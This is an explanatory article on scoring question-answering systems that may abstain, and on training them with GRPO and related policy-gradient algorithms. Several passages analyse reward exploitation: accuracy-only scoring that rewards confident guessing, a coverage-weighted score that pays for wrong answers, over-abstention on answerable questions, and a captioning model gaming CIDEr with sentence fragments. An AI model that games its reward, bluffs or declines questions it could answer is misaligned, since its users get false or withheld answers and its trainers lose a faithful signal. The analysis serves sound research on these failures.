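# Reliability metrics as reinforcement-learning rewards: group-relative policy optimisation and how the reward can be exploited

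## What reliability metrics measure and why they have no gradient

A reliability metric scores a question-answering system on its correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which are replies such as "I don't know". Accuracy counts only correct answers, so it treats wrong answers and abstentions alike. Researchers use reliability metrics to compare systems, and they also use them, or similar scores, as rewards in reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model produces replies, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. One widely used algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the scores of several replies to the same question.

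A model trained on a score may learn to raise that score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, for instance by declining questions it could have answered. Whether it does so depends a good deal on the metric's formula, and two formulas that look equally sensible can encourage opposite behaviours.

### Sampling, checking and abstaining

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all the replies it may write to a prompt, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a "policy". A rollout is one complete reply sampled from the policy during training. Two rollouts for the same question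 can differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

Scoring a reply requires a correctness check, which can be crude for short factual answers. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) accept a reply to a trivia question if it contains the reference answer. For arithmetic, they use a second language model to extract the answer before comparing it with the reference. Software benchmarks run unit tests. None of these checks is perfect, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

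The scorer also has to recognise an abstention. Most set-ups look for a refusal in the reply. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) instead has the model write an answer every time, followed by "sure" or "unsure", and counts "unsure" as an abstention.

Once every reply falls into one of the three classes, two quantities describe how a model uses its option to abstain. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) applied both to models that answer questions about images. It found that models with more than 70% accuracy on a standard benchmark could answer fewer than 7.5% of its questions if they used their raw probabilities to decide when to abstain and had to keep selective risk to 1%.

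### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues make the clearest case for reliability metrics. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has no idea should still guess, because even a guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

Their formal version covers any "binary" grader, meaning one that scores every reply 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct. The proof is that some answer has a positive probability, however small, of being correct, so its expected score is above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

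Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, but an honest abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

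OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On an accuracy leaderboard, o4-mini would rank two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

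*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed successor by the same team, adds a small experiment. The team applied a simple safeguard to four frontier models from late 2025. Each model generated two replies independently, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. Across 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for every model, so a developer who chose by accuracy would discard it.

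The mathematical part of this argument is beyond dispute, but it concerns the best strategy on a test. Kalai and colleagues also make a claim about how laboratories work. They say that benchmark scores shape the models because developers in effect optimise these scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. This claim is plausible and consistent with training experiments. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that abstention fell to almost nothing when they rewarded a model for correct answers and penalised all other responses equally.

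### A price for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, an old method that several national exams have used. The error-penalised score gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ ≥ 0 is the error penalty. A model's score on a set of questions is its average score per question.

Suppose that a model's answer to some question has probability p of being correct. The expected score from answering is

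p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, and the rule "answer above it, abstain below it" carries the name of Chow, whose 1970 paper is an early formal treatment of the trade-off between errors and rejections. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 3 it is 0.75, with λ = 9 it is 0.9, and with λ = 0 it is 0, which brings back plain accuracy and its advice always to guess. The formula also runs backwards: to set a threshold t, choose λ = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 beside the threshold 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, and the 2026 paper has 3.)

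An examiner can get the same effect without negative scores. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the error-penalised scores, so the two schemes rank models identically. For example, at t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

The same score appears under several names. Effective reliability, which Whitehead and colleagues proposed for questions about images, gives 0 for abstaining and −c for an answer that is entirely wrong, so their cost c is λ. It differs only in the credit for a good answer. Their benchmark has ten human answers per question, and an answer that matches only one, two or three of them earns part of a point. Where answers are either right or wrong, effective reliability and the error-penalised score are the same. Whitehead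 and colleagues report effective reliability at costs of 1, 10 and 100, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5, about 0.91 and about 0.99. They also prove a bound: a model that abstains exactly when it would have been wrong has an effective reliability equal to its accuracy, whatever the cost.

Wei and colleagues define a truthfulness score as w1 times the share of correct answers, plus w2 times the share of abstentions, minus w3 times the share of wrong answers. With their default weights of 1, 0 and 1, this is the error-penalised score at λ = 1. For general weights, the same algebra as before gives an answering threshold of (w2 + w3)/(w1 + w3). Raising either the credit for abstaining or the penalty for errors therefore raises the threshold.

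None of this determines what λ should be. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong load limit for a lift may kill people. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. They have modest evidence that this can work. Once the instructions stated how errors were scored, GPT-5-mini, which often abstains on SimpleQA by default, also overtook o4-mini in accuracy. If the penalty is not stated, choosing λ means deciding whose mistakes matter and how much, and no single model can be best for every λ unless it is always right.

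### Four models and a hundred questions

In this example, four models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, 60 correctly. Model B answers 40, 38 of them correctly. Model C answers only one question and gets it right. Model D abstains on every question. The last two columns give each model's total points under the error-penalised score.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy among answered questions | Points at λ = 1 | Points at λ = 3 |
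|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 20 | −60 |
| B | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38% | 95% | 36 | 32 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy ranks A first despite its forty errors. Accuracy among answered questions, which is one minus selective risk, ranks C first, though C is useless. This measure is undefined for D because it divides zero by zero. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Contrast* that the abstention rate has a similar problem, since on its own it rewards abstaining on everything. The error-penalised score ranks B first at both penalties.

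The columns for λ also show how much the ranking of A and B depends on the penalty. They tie when 60 − 40λ equals 38 − 2λ, at a λ of about 0.58, and A wins below that. The corresponding answering threshold is about 0.37. If A and B give the same replies to the 40 questions that B answers, this is also A's accuracy on the other 60, where it gets 22 right. Those extra guesses are worth making only if a 37% chance of being correct is good enough.

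At λ = 3, model A, which is right three times in five, scores below model D, which answers nothing. OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show the same effect. At λ = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, so a model that refused every question would beat both with a score of zero. A penalty of a twentieth of a point per error is enough to reverse the two models' order on the accuracy leaderboard.

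B scores 36 points, but a model that knows what A knows could score at most 60, by abstaining exactly where A goes wrong. B may have abstained on the missing 22 questions because it could not tell them from the hard ones, or because it has become too cautious. The error-penalised score is lower in either case and does not show the cause. Researchers have tried to build into the metric a check on over-abstention, meaning abstention on questions that the model would answer correctly often enough for answering to raise its expected score.

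### A score that pays for errors

Xu and colleagues start from two quantities: accuracy, and "truthfulness" in a sense different from the TruthRL one, namely the share of replies that are not wrong. Their reliability score is a weighted average of the two,

α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy.

Since truthfulness is accuracy plus the share of abstentions, this simplifies to accuracy plus α times the share of abstentions. With a fixed α, it is sound and equivalent to the abstention-credit scheme above, with α as the answering threshold.

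The trouble comes from the next step. Xu and colleagues do not fix α but set it equal to coverage. Their reasoning is that a model that rarely answers needs encouragement to help, so its accuracy should weigh more, and a model that answers nearly everything needs encouragement to be careful, so its truthfulness should weigh more. Writing a for coverage, the score becomes

accuracy + a(1 − a).

The second term does not depend on whether any answer is correct. It is zero for a model that answers every question or none, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model answers half. So a model that answers fewer than half of the questions can raise its score by replacing abstentions with wrong answers.

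In the example above, B has a reliability score of 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.62, slightly higher than A's 0.60. If B answers ten more questions and gets them all wrong, its accuracy stays at 38%, its coverage rises to 50%, and its reliability score rises to 0.63. Its error-penalised score at λ = 1 falls from 36 points to 26.

An and Xu raised this objection and support it with an extreme case. On a test made up only of unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains gets a reliability score of 0, and a model that invents answers to half of the questions gets 0.25. They conclude that the score encourages hallucination. This is true of the formula only when the model answers fewer than half of the questions. Above half, each additional wrong answer lowers the score. The metric is still a poor training target, because the point at which it switches from rewarding wrong answers to penalising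 them is arbitrary.

### F1_rel and the table behind it

The replacement that An and Xu propose, F1_rel, approaches over-abstention through the model's own past. They put each test question to the model before abstention training and again afterwards. A question counts as known if the initial model answered it correctly and as unknown if not. The replies of the trained model then fall into five cells:

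| | Trained model correct | Trained model wrong | Trained model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Unknown question | – | N4 | N5 |

N3 is the count of needless abstentions and N4 the count of errors on questions that the initial model also got wrong. (A sentence in the paper's text swaps these two labels; its table and formulas agree with the version here.)

From the table come two F1 scores. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. For answering, precision is the share of correct replies among all answers, N1/(N1 + N2 + N4), and recall is the share of known questions that the model still answers correctly, N1/(N1 + N2 + N3). For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, N5/(N3 + N5), and recall is the share of unknown questions on which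 the model abstains, N5/(N4 + N5). Hence

F1_ans = 2N1/(2N1 + 2N2 + N3 + N4)

F1_abs = 2N5/(N3 + N4 + 2N5)

and F1_rel is the harmonic mean of F1_ans and F1_abs.

Let model A from the example be the initial model, with 60 known and 40 unknown questions, and let the others be trained versions of it. Suppose that B's 38 correct answers are all on known questions and its two errors are on unknown ones. Then B's F1_ans, F1_abs and F1_rel are all 0.76. Model C has an F1_rel of 0.06. A never abstains and D never answers, so the harmonic mean gives both an F1_rel of 0. Neither component alone gives 0 to both models. D, for example, has an F1_abs of 0.57.

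That weakness of F1_abs shows up in real results. R-Tuning takes the training questions a model got wrong, changes their answers to "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. An and Xu applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using training questions from one dataset, and then tested the model on Natural Questions, a different dataset of Google Search queries. F1_abs was high, at 84.5 out of 100, even though accuracy had fallen from 27.6% to 4.5%. F1_rel was 38.7.

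R-Tuning's F1_abs of 84.5 is only half a point higher than the score for refusing every question. If the initial model gets 27.6% of the questions right, 72.4% are unknown, and a model that refused every question would have an F1_abs of 84.0. Two related methods in the same comparison score 84.8 and 84.2, with accuracies of 6.3% and 6.7%. When most questions are unknown, F1_abs provides very little information, and F1_rel reflects the collapse only because F1_ans, at 25.1, lowers it.

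F1_rel requires a record of what the initial model could answer, so it suits comparing training methods but not unrelated models, as An and Xu acknowledge. The error-penalised score needs no such record. The table also has no cell for questions that the initial model got wrong and the trained model gets right. Such cases are not rare, since An and Xu's training method raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on one benchmark from 48.8% to 59.4%. In the extreme case that they use against the older reliability score, where the model knows none of the answers, F1_rel is zero for the half-guesser and undefined (zero over zero) for the perfect abstainer. They use F1_abs there instead, which ranks the two correctly.

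### Why none of these scores has a gradient

Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, the numbers that determine their output. To choose the direction of each adjustment, the training algorithm needs a gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective changes as each weight changes. Ordinary pretraining on text supplies one because the objective is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, which varies smoothly with the weights. A reliability metric has no such gradient, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

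Sampling is one reason that reliability metrics have no usable gradient. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.62, "Sydney" 0.30 and "I don't know" 0.08. To sample, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "Canberra" if the number is below 0.62. If the number is 0.4, a small change in the weights that raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.63 leaves the output and the score unchanged. If the number is 0.625, the same change switches the output to "Canberra" and the score jumps. For any given random number, the score therefore stays flat as the weights change, except at isolated points where it jumps. The slope is either zero or nonexistent, so the algorithm cannot use it to work out how to adjust the weights. Always taking the most probable token does not help, because the output stays the same until another token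 becomes more probable.

Sampling blocks the gradient even if the scorer is smooth. Xu and colleagues trained a second neural network, a reward model, to score each reply on a continuous scale. But the reply is sampled text, and there are no intermediate steps between words such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", so the score's gradient can't pass back through the text to the network that wrote it.

The other reason, which would hold even if no words were sampled, is that the scores consist of counts and thresholds. The models that Whitehead and colleagues studied, for example, write no text. They pick the most probable answer from a fixed list and give it only if a confidence value is above a cut-off. The confidence value varies smoothly with the weights, but coverage changes only when a confidence value crosses the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, a rise in confidence from 0.71 to 0.74 leaves the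 question unanswered and coverage unchanged. Correctness is also a step, since a reply either matches the reference or doesn't. The number of matching replies can therefore change only by whole numbers, and F1_rel is a ratio built from such counts. An engineer can replace a hard cut-off with a smooth curve that approximates it, which may be enough for a classifier, but a language model would still have the sampling problem.

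What does vary smoothly is the expected score, the average over everything that the policy might write. In the Canberra example at λ = 1 it is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. If the weights change so that "Canberra" has probability 0.63 and "Sydney" 0.29, the expected score rises to 0.34. In general, for a question x and a policy π with weights θ,

expected score = Σ π_θ(y | x) × s(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies y and s(x, y) is the score of one reply. The scores in this sum are constants, however jagged the rule that produced them. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and they have gradients. The obstacle is the length of the sum: a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different texts of just ten tokens. No algorithm can add them up, so training has to estimate the gradient of the expected score from a handful of sampled replies.

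## How group-relative policy optimisation learns from a score without a gradient

GRPO can estimate the gradient of the expected score from a few sampled replies, even though the score of a single reply has no gradient. It uses an identity that turns the gradient of a sum over all possible replies into an average over replies the policy generates.

### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to reply y, r(y) the score of that reply, J the expected score, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights. Then

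J = Σ π(y) r(y),

and, since the scores are constants,

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly. When a program samples replies and takes an average, each reply counts in proportion to its probability, and the terms here have no such factor. The derivative of a logarithm supplies it. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇log π(y), and the sum becomes

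∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r ∇log π],

where E is the average over replies that the policy itself writes. The program can now draw a reply, score it, and multiply the score by ∇log π(y). A single product may be far off, but the average over many draws equals the true gradient. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

The term ∇log π(y) is easy to compute. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and pretraining computes the gradient of the same kind of sum for human-written text. The update is therefore ordinary next-token training on the model's own reply, multiplied by the score. It makes the reply more probable if the score is positive and less probable if the score is negative. The scorer can be any program, because the update uses only the number it returns.

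To apply the rule to the Canberra example, suppose the network computes one raw number, called a logit, for each of the three possible replies, then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The derivative of log π for the sampled reply with respect to its own logit is then 1 minus its probability. The derivative with respect to any other reply's logit is the negative of that other reply's probability. With λ = 1, the possible updates are as follows.

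| Sampled reply | Probability | Score | Change to "Canberra" | Change to "Sydney" | Change to "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.62 | +1 | +0.38 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | −1 | +0.62 | −0.70 | +0.08 |
| "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | +0.42 | −0.40 | −0.03 |

The last row equals the gradient of the expected score. It raises "Canberra" and lowers "Sydney". It also slightly lowers "I don't know", because abstaining scores zero, which is below the expected score of 0.32.

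### Baselines

Adding 10 points to every score would not change what the model ought to learn or the gradient of the expected score, but it would change the individual updates. "Sydney" would score 9 instead of −1, so sampling it would raise its logit by 6.3. Other samples would offset this on average, but any single update would be mostly noise, with a variance of about 50 summed over the three logits.

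The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every score before multiplying. In the shifted example, subtracting the expected score of 10.32 reduces the variance from about 50 to about 0.2. The subtraction introduces no bias, because the extra term averages to zero:

E[b ∇log π] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires only that b does not depend on the sampled reply. It can depend on the question and can change during training.

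A baseline can also add noise. In the original Canberra example, the scores are already close to zero, and subtracting 0.32 raises the variance from about 0.08 to about 0.2. Baselines are useful when a model trains on many questions of different difficulty. On an easy question, almost every reply scores +1, and without a baseline the algorithm would keep reinforcing whichever replies it sampled. Subtracting the model's usual score on that question leaves only the part of the score that distinguishes one reply from another.

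### From BLEU to DeepSeekMath

Researchers working on machine translation and summarisation faced the problem of a score without a gradient long before anyone rewarded language models for abstaining. They trained their systems to predict the next word but judged them by BLEU and ROUGE, which count the short word sequences that an output shares with a human reference. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used these metrics directly as rewards. It built on REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave in 1992 to the sampled update described above.

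The team could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialised network, which has roughly 10,000 words to choose from at every step and almost never writes a sentence worth reinforcing. They began instead with ordinary next-word training, which on one dataset narrowed the network's effective choice to about 50 words per step. They then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it backwards until it covered the whole sentence. They trained a small linear model to predict the reward and used its prediction as the baseline. The BLEU score on German–English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73, and the ROUGE score on headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22.

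The gains did not carry over from one metric to another. When Ranzato and colleagues trained the headline-writing model on ROUGE, it scored 5.80 on BLEU, while a model with ordinary training scored 8.16.

A year later, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM (2016) found a baseline that required no extra model. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, they trained image-captioning systems on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with human captions of the same image. Their baseline was the CIDEr score of the caption the model would produce at test time, when it takes the most probable word at each step. Training made sampled captions more probable if they scored higher than this one and less probable if they scored lower. Averaged over four training runs, CIDEr was 110.4 with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one, so adding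 either baseline made more difference than the choice between them.

The IBM team also encountered an early case of reward gaming. At first they left the end-of-sentence marker out of the CIDEr calculation, and the training gains came largely from fragments such as "with a", even though the version of CIDEr they used has built-in defences against gaming. Counting the marker as a word solved the problem.

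The self-critical baseline gave higher variance than a learned baseline early in training, when most sampled captions score well below the most probable one. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced it with a baseline that Mnih and Rezende had proposed in 2016, and reported faster training and better captions. Captioning researchers have also used the average score of several captions sampled for the same image as the baseline, as in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024). GRPO uses the same kind of baseline.

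Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was for some years the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for large language models. Its baseline comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward from an unfinished reply. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it must predict the reward at every token, while the scorer typically gives only one number at the end of a reply.

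*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which removes the critic. The researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 replies to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On a smaller model, GRPO also beat a method that trains on correct replies with equal weight and ignores the rest. This matters for reliability metrics because the other method treats an error and an abstention alike.

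GRPO still needs something to produce the scores. DeepSeek's original runs used a trained reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as working without a reward model, which is true only when a fixed rule produces the scores.

### One step of GRPO

A GRPO step starts with a frozen copy of the current policy, which the literature calls the old policy. For each question in a batch, the old policy writes a group of G replies, and the scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

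A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation).

This is the advantage of reply i, and every token in the reply receives it. The mean is the baseline. The division, called group normalisation, gives every group's advantages the same overall spread, whatever the scale of its rewards, but it also distorts how much a given error penalty counts.

GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase an objective. For one group, the objective is the average over the G replies of

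(1/length) × Σ [min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD],

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the policy that is now changing, divided by its probability under the old policy. At the first update the two policies are identical and every ρ is 1. The gradient of ρ is then simply ∇log π for that token, so the first part of the formula is the policy gradient with A in place of the raw score.

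Sampling replies takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates with the same group. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the replies, and the estimate becomes less trustworthy the further the weights move. The clip limits how much the objective can gain from this movement. For example, if ε = 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, the objective stops growing once that probability rises above 0.12 when the token's advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 when it is negative. The "min" applies these limits only to movement in the intended direction, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction.

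The clip may matter less than the formula suggests. DeepSeek's team made only one update per batch, so the clip never took effect. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human preferences with PPO and found that the clip took effect less than 5% of the time and that switching it off made no meaningful difference.

The last term, βD, is the KL anchor. It penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model with which training began. For each token, let q be the reference model's probability divided by the current policy's. *DeepSeekMath* uses

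D = q − log q − 1,

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Averaged over tokens that the current policy samples, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the gradient, the anchor changes a token's multiplier from A to A + β(q − 1). DeepSeek's team set β to 0.04. If training has made a token five times as probable as it was in the reference model, q is 0.2 and the anchor subtracts 0.032 from the advantage. If the token has become a fifth as probable, q is 5 and the anchor adds 0.16. Since q can't fall below zero, the anchor never subtracts more than β, however probable a token becomes, which is one reason it can fail to stop a steady drift. In the iterative version of GRPO, the trainer also resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, so the anchor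 moves with the policy.

Some trainers leave out the anchor to the reference model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the anchor exists to keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate. A fixed rule that checks the final answer is not limited to that kind of text, so they set β to zero and save the memory that the reference model would occupy. Their argument is sound on the scorer's accuracy, but it does not cover the case in which the rule scores every reply correctly and still rewards the wrong habit.

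### Eight replies to one question

Groups of 64 are large. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) used eight replies per question, with the same β of 0.04, to train a small model to reason about images. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions, and the reward is the error-penalised score.

| Reply | Number | Reward at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 3 | Advantage at λ = 3 |
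|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1 | +1.44 | +1 | +1.11 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1 | −1.12 | −3 | −1.26 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.52 |

At λ = 3 the rewards add up to 2 − 9 = −7, so their mean is −0.875. Their standard deviation is 1.69. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 + 0.875)/1.69 = 1.11, and an abstention has (0 + 0.875)/1.69 = 0.52. At λ = 1 the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation 0.78. (These standard deviations come from dividing the squared deviations by eight. Software that divides by seven gets advantages about 6% smaller.)

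An abstention scores zero, so its advantage is (0 − mean)/(standard deviation). This is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, as it is under both penalties. GRPO compares replies only with each other, so a reply that scores zero becomes more probable if the others score below zero on average.

With c correct and w wrong answers, the group's mean reward is negative when c is less than λw. This is equivalent to the share of correct answers among the answered replies, c/(c + w), being below the answering threshold, λ/(1 + λ). In the example, this share is two out of five, or 0.4, so the mean is negative both at λ = 1, where the threshold is 0.5, and at λ = 3, where it is 0.75. The mean would be zero at λ = 2/3, where the threshold is also 0.4. Abstentions do not affect the sign. GRPO thus applies Chow's rule, using the model's success rate within the group as an estimate of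 its probability of being correct.

This estimate is rough when there are few answers. Suppose 80% of the model's answers to some question are right, so that answering scores better on average than abstaining at λ = 3. In a group with five answers and three abstentions, the mean is positive only if at least four of the five answers are right. About 26% of such groups would fall short and push the model towards abstaining on a question it should answer. Larger groups make this mistake rarer. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, the other groups would outweigh the mistaken ones in the long run, because the estimate would still point in the right direction on average.

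The correct answers have the highest advantage at both penalties, so the update favours right answers over wrong ones. It also shifts probability between answering and abstaining, and the summed advantages measure this shift. At λ = 3, the two correct answers contribute +2.22 and the three wrong ones −3.77, for a net push of −1.55 on answering, while the three abstentions together receive +1.55. At λ = 1, the totals are −0.48 for answering and +0.48 for abstaining. A model that could learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones would benefit mostly from the preference for right answers. If it cannot, only the shift towards abstaining remains, and this is about three times as strong at λ = 3 as at λ = 1.

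### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight replies earn the same reward, every reward's difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations typically add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. All the advantages are then zero, and the group affects the weights only through the KL anchor.

A group of eight correct answers produces no update, which is harmless. But eight wrong answers also produce no update, although at λ = 3 each loses three points that an abstention would have saved. GRPO can only shift probability among replies in the group, and this group contains no abstention to compare with the wrong answers. Similarly, eight abstentions on a question the model could have answered produce no update towards answering it.

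How often a group of replies includes an abstention depends on the starting model. If the model abstains on a question with probability 0.08, as in the Canberra example, a group of eight will include at least one abstention about 49% of the time. With a probability of 0.01, that falls to 8%, and even a group of 64 would raise it only to 47%. A model that almost never abstains therefore learns very slowly from a penalty on errors, however large λ is.

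*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several sampled answers but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. The paper concludes that training made correct answers more frequent without giving the model new abilities.

### RLOO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Several algorithms share GRPO's basic design and differ in how they compute the advantage, how they weight tokens, or which groups they keep.

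GRPO's group mean includes the reply under evaluation, which breaks the condition that a baseline must not depend on the sampled reply. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, instead compares each reply with the mean of the others, so its estimate is unbiased. In a group of G replies, a reply's distance from the full mean is always (G − 1)/G times its distance from the mean of the others. With eight replies the factor is 7/8, so GRPO's baseline shrinks the update slightly but does not change its direction.

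RLOO also drops the clip and the division by the standard deviation, treats the whole reply as a single action, and puts the KL penalty into the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it consistently outperformed PPO when they trained on human preferences. Even REINFORCE without the leave-one-out baseline outperformed PPO, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained model. Such a model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so noise is much less of a problem than it was for Ranzato and colleagues' randomly initialised network.

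Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") removes two divisions from GRPO, one by the standard deviation and one by the length of the reply. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all replies earn the same reward. They object to dividing by length because it makes the size of a token's update depend on the length of the reply. A wrong answer of 400 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training favours longer wrong answers. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing longer during training and maintained reasoning performance.

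Liu and colleagues studied mathematics without abstentions, but the same arithmetic applies to abstentions. In the example group at λ = 3, if an abstention has 10 tokens and a correct answer with its reasoning has 100, GRPO gives each token of the abstention a weight of 0.52/10 = 0.052 and each token of the correct answer a weight of 1.11/100 = 0.011. Each abstention token gets nearly five times the weight, even though the abstention has the smaller advantage.

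The next table gives the advantages that the algorithms assign to the example group at λ = 3, before any division by length.

| Algorithm | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and DAPO | +1.11 | −1.26 | +0.52 |
| Dr. GRPO | +1.88 | −2.13 | +0.88 |
| RLOO | +2.14 | −2.43 | +1.00 |

Within a single group, the rows are multiples of each other, so the choice of row affects how much this question counts relative to other questions, but not which of its replies gain.

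DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation) calculates advantages as GRPO does but changes most of the rest of the method. According to *DAPO* (2025), it divides the sum over all tokens by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token has the same weight in a short reply as in a long one. It also has separate lower and upper clip limits. A single limit of 20% lets a token's probability rise only from 0.01 to 0.012 before the clip takes effect. DAPO's higher upper limit lets the probability of such rare tokens rise further, which could matter for a model that seldom abstains. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) lists another change, a reward term that discourages overly long replies, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that DAPO has no KL anchor.

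DAPO uses dynamic sampling to avoid training on groups that provide no learning signal. The trainer samples more questions than it needs and discards those groups, so every batch is full of usable comparisons. *Learning from Hard Prompts* says that a group is kept if its replies differ in reward, whereas the formula in *DAPO* requires at least one correct reply and at least one incorrect reply. The two conditions are equivalent for mathematics problems where the reward depends only on correctness.

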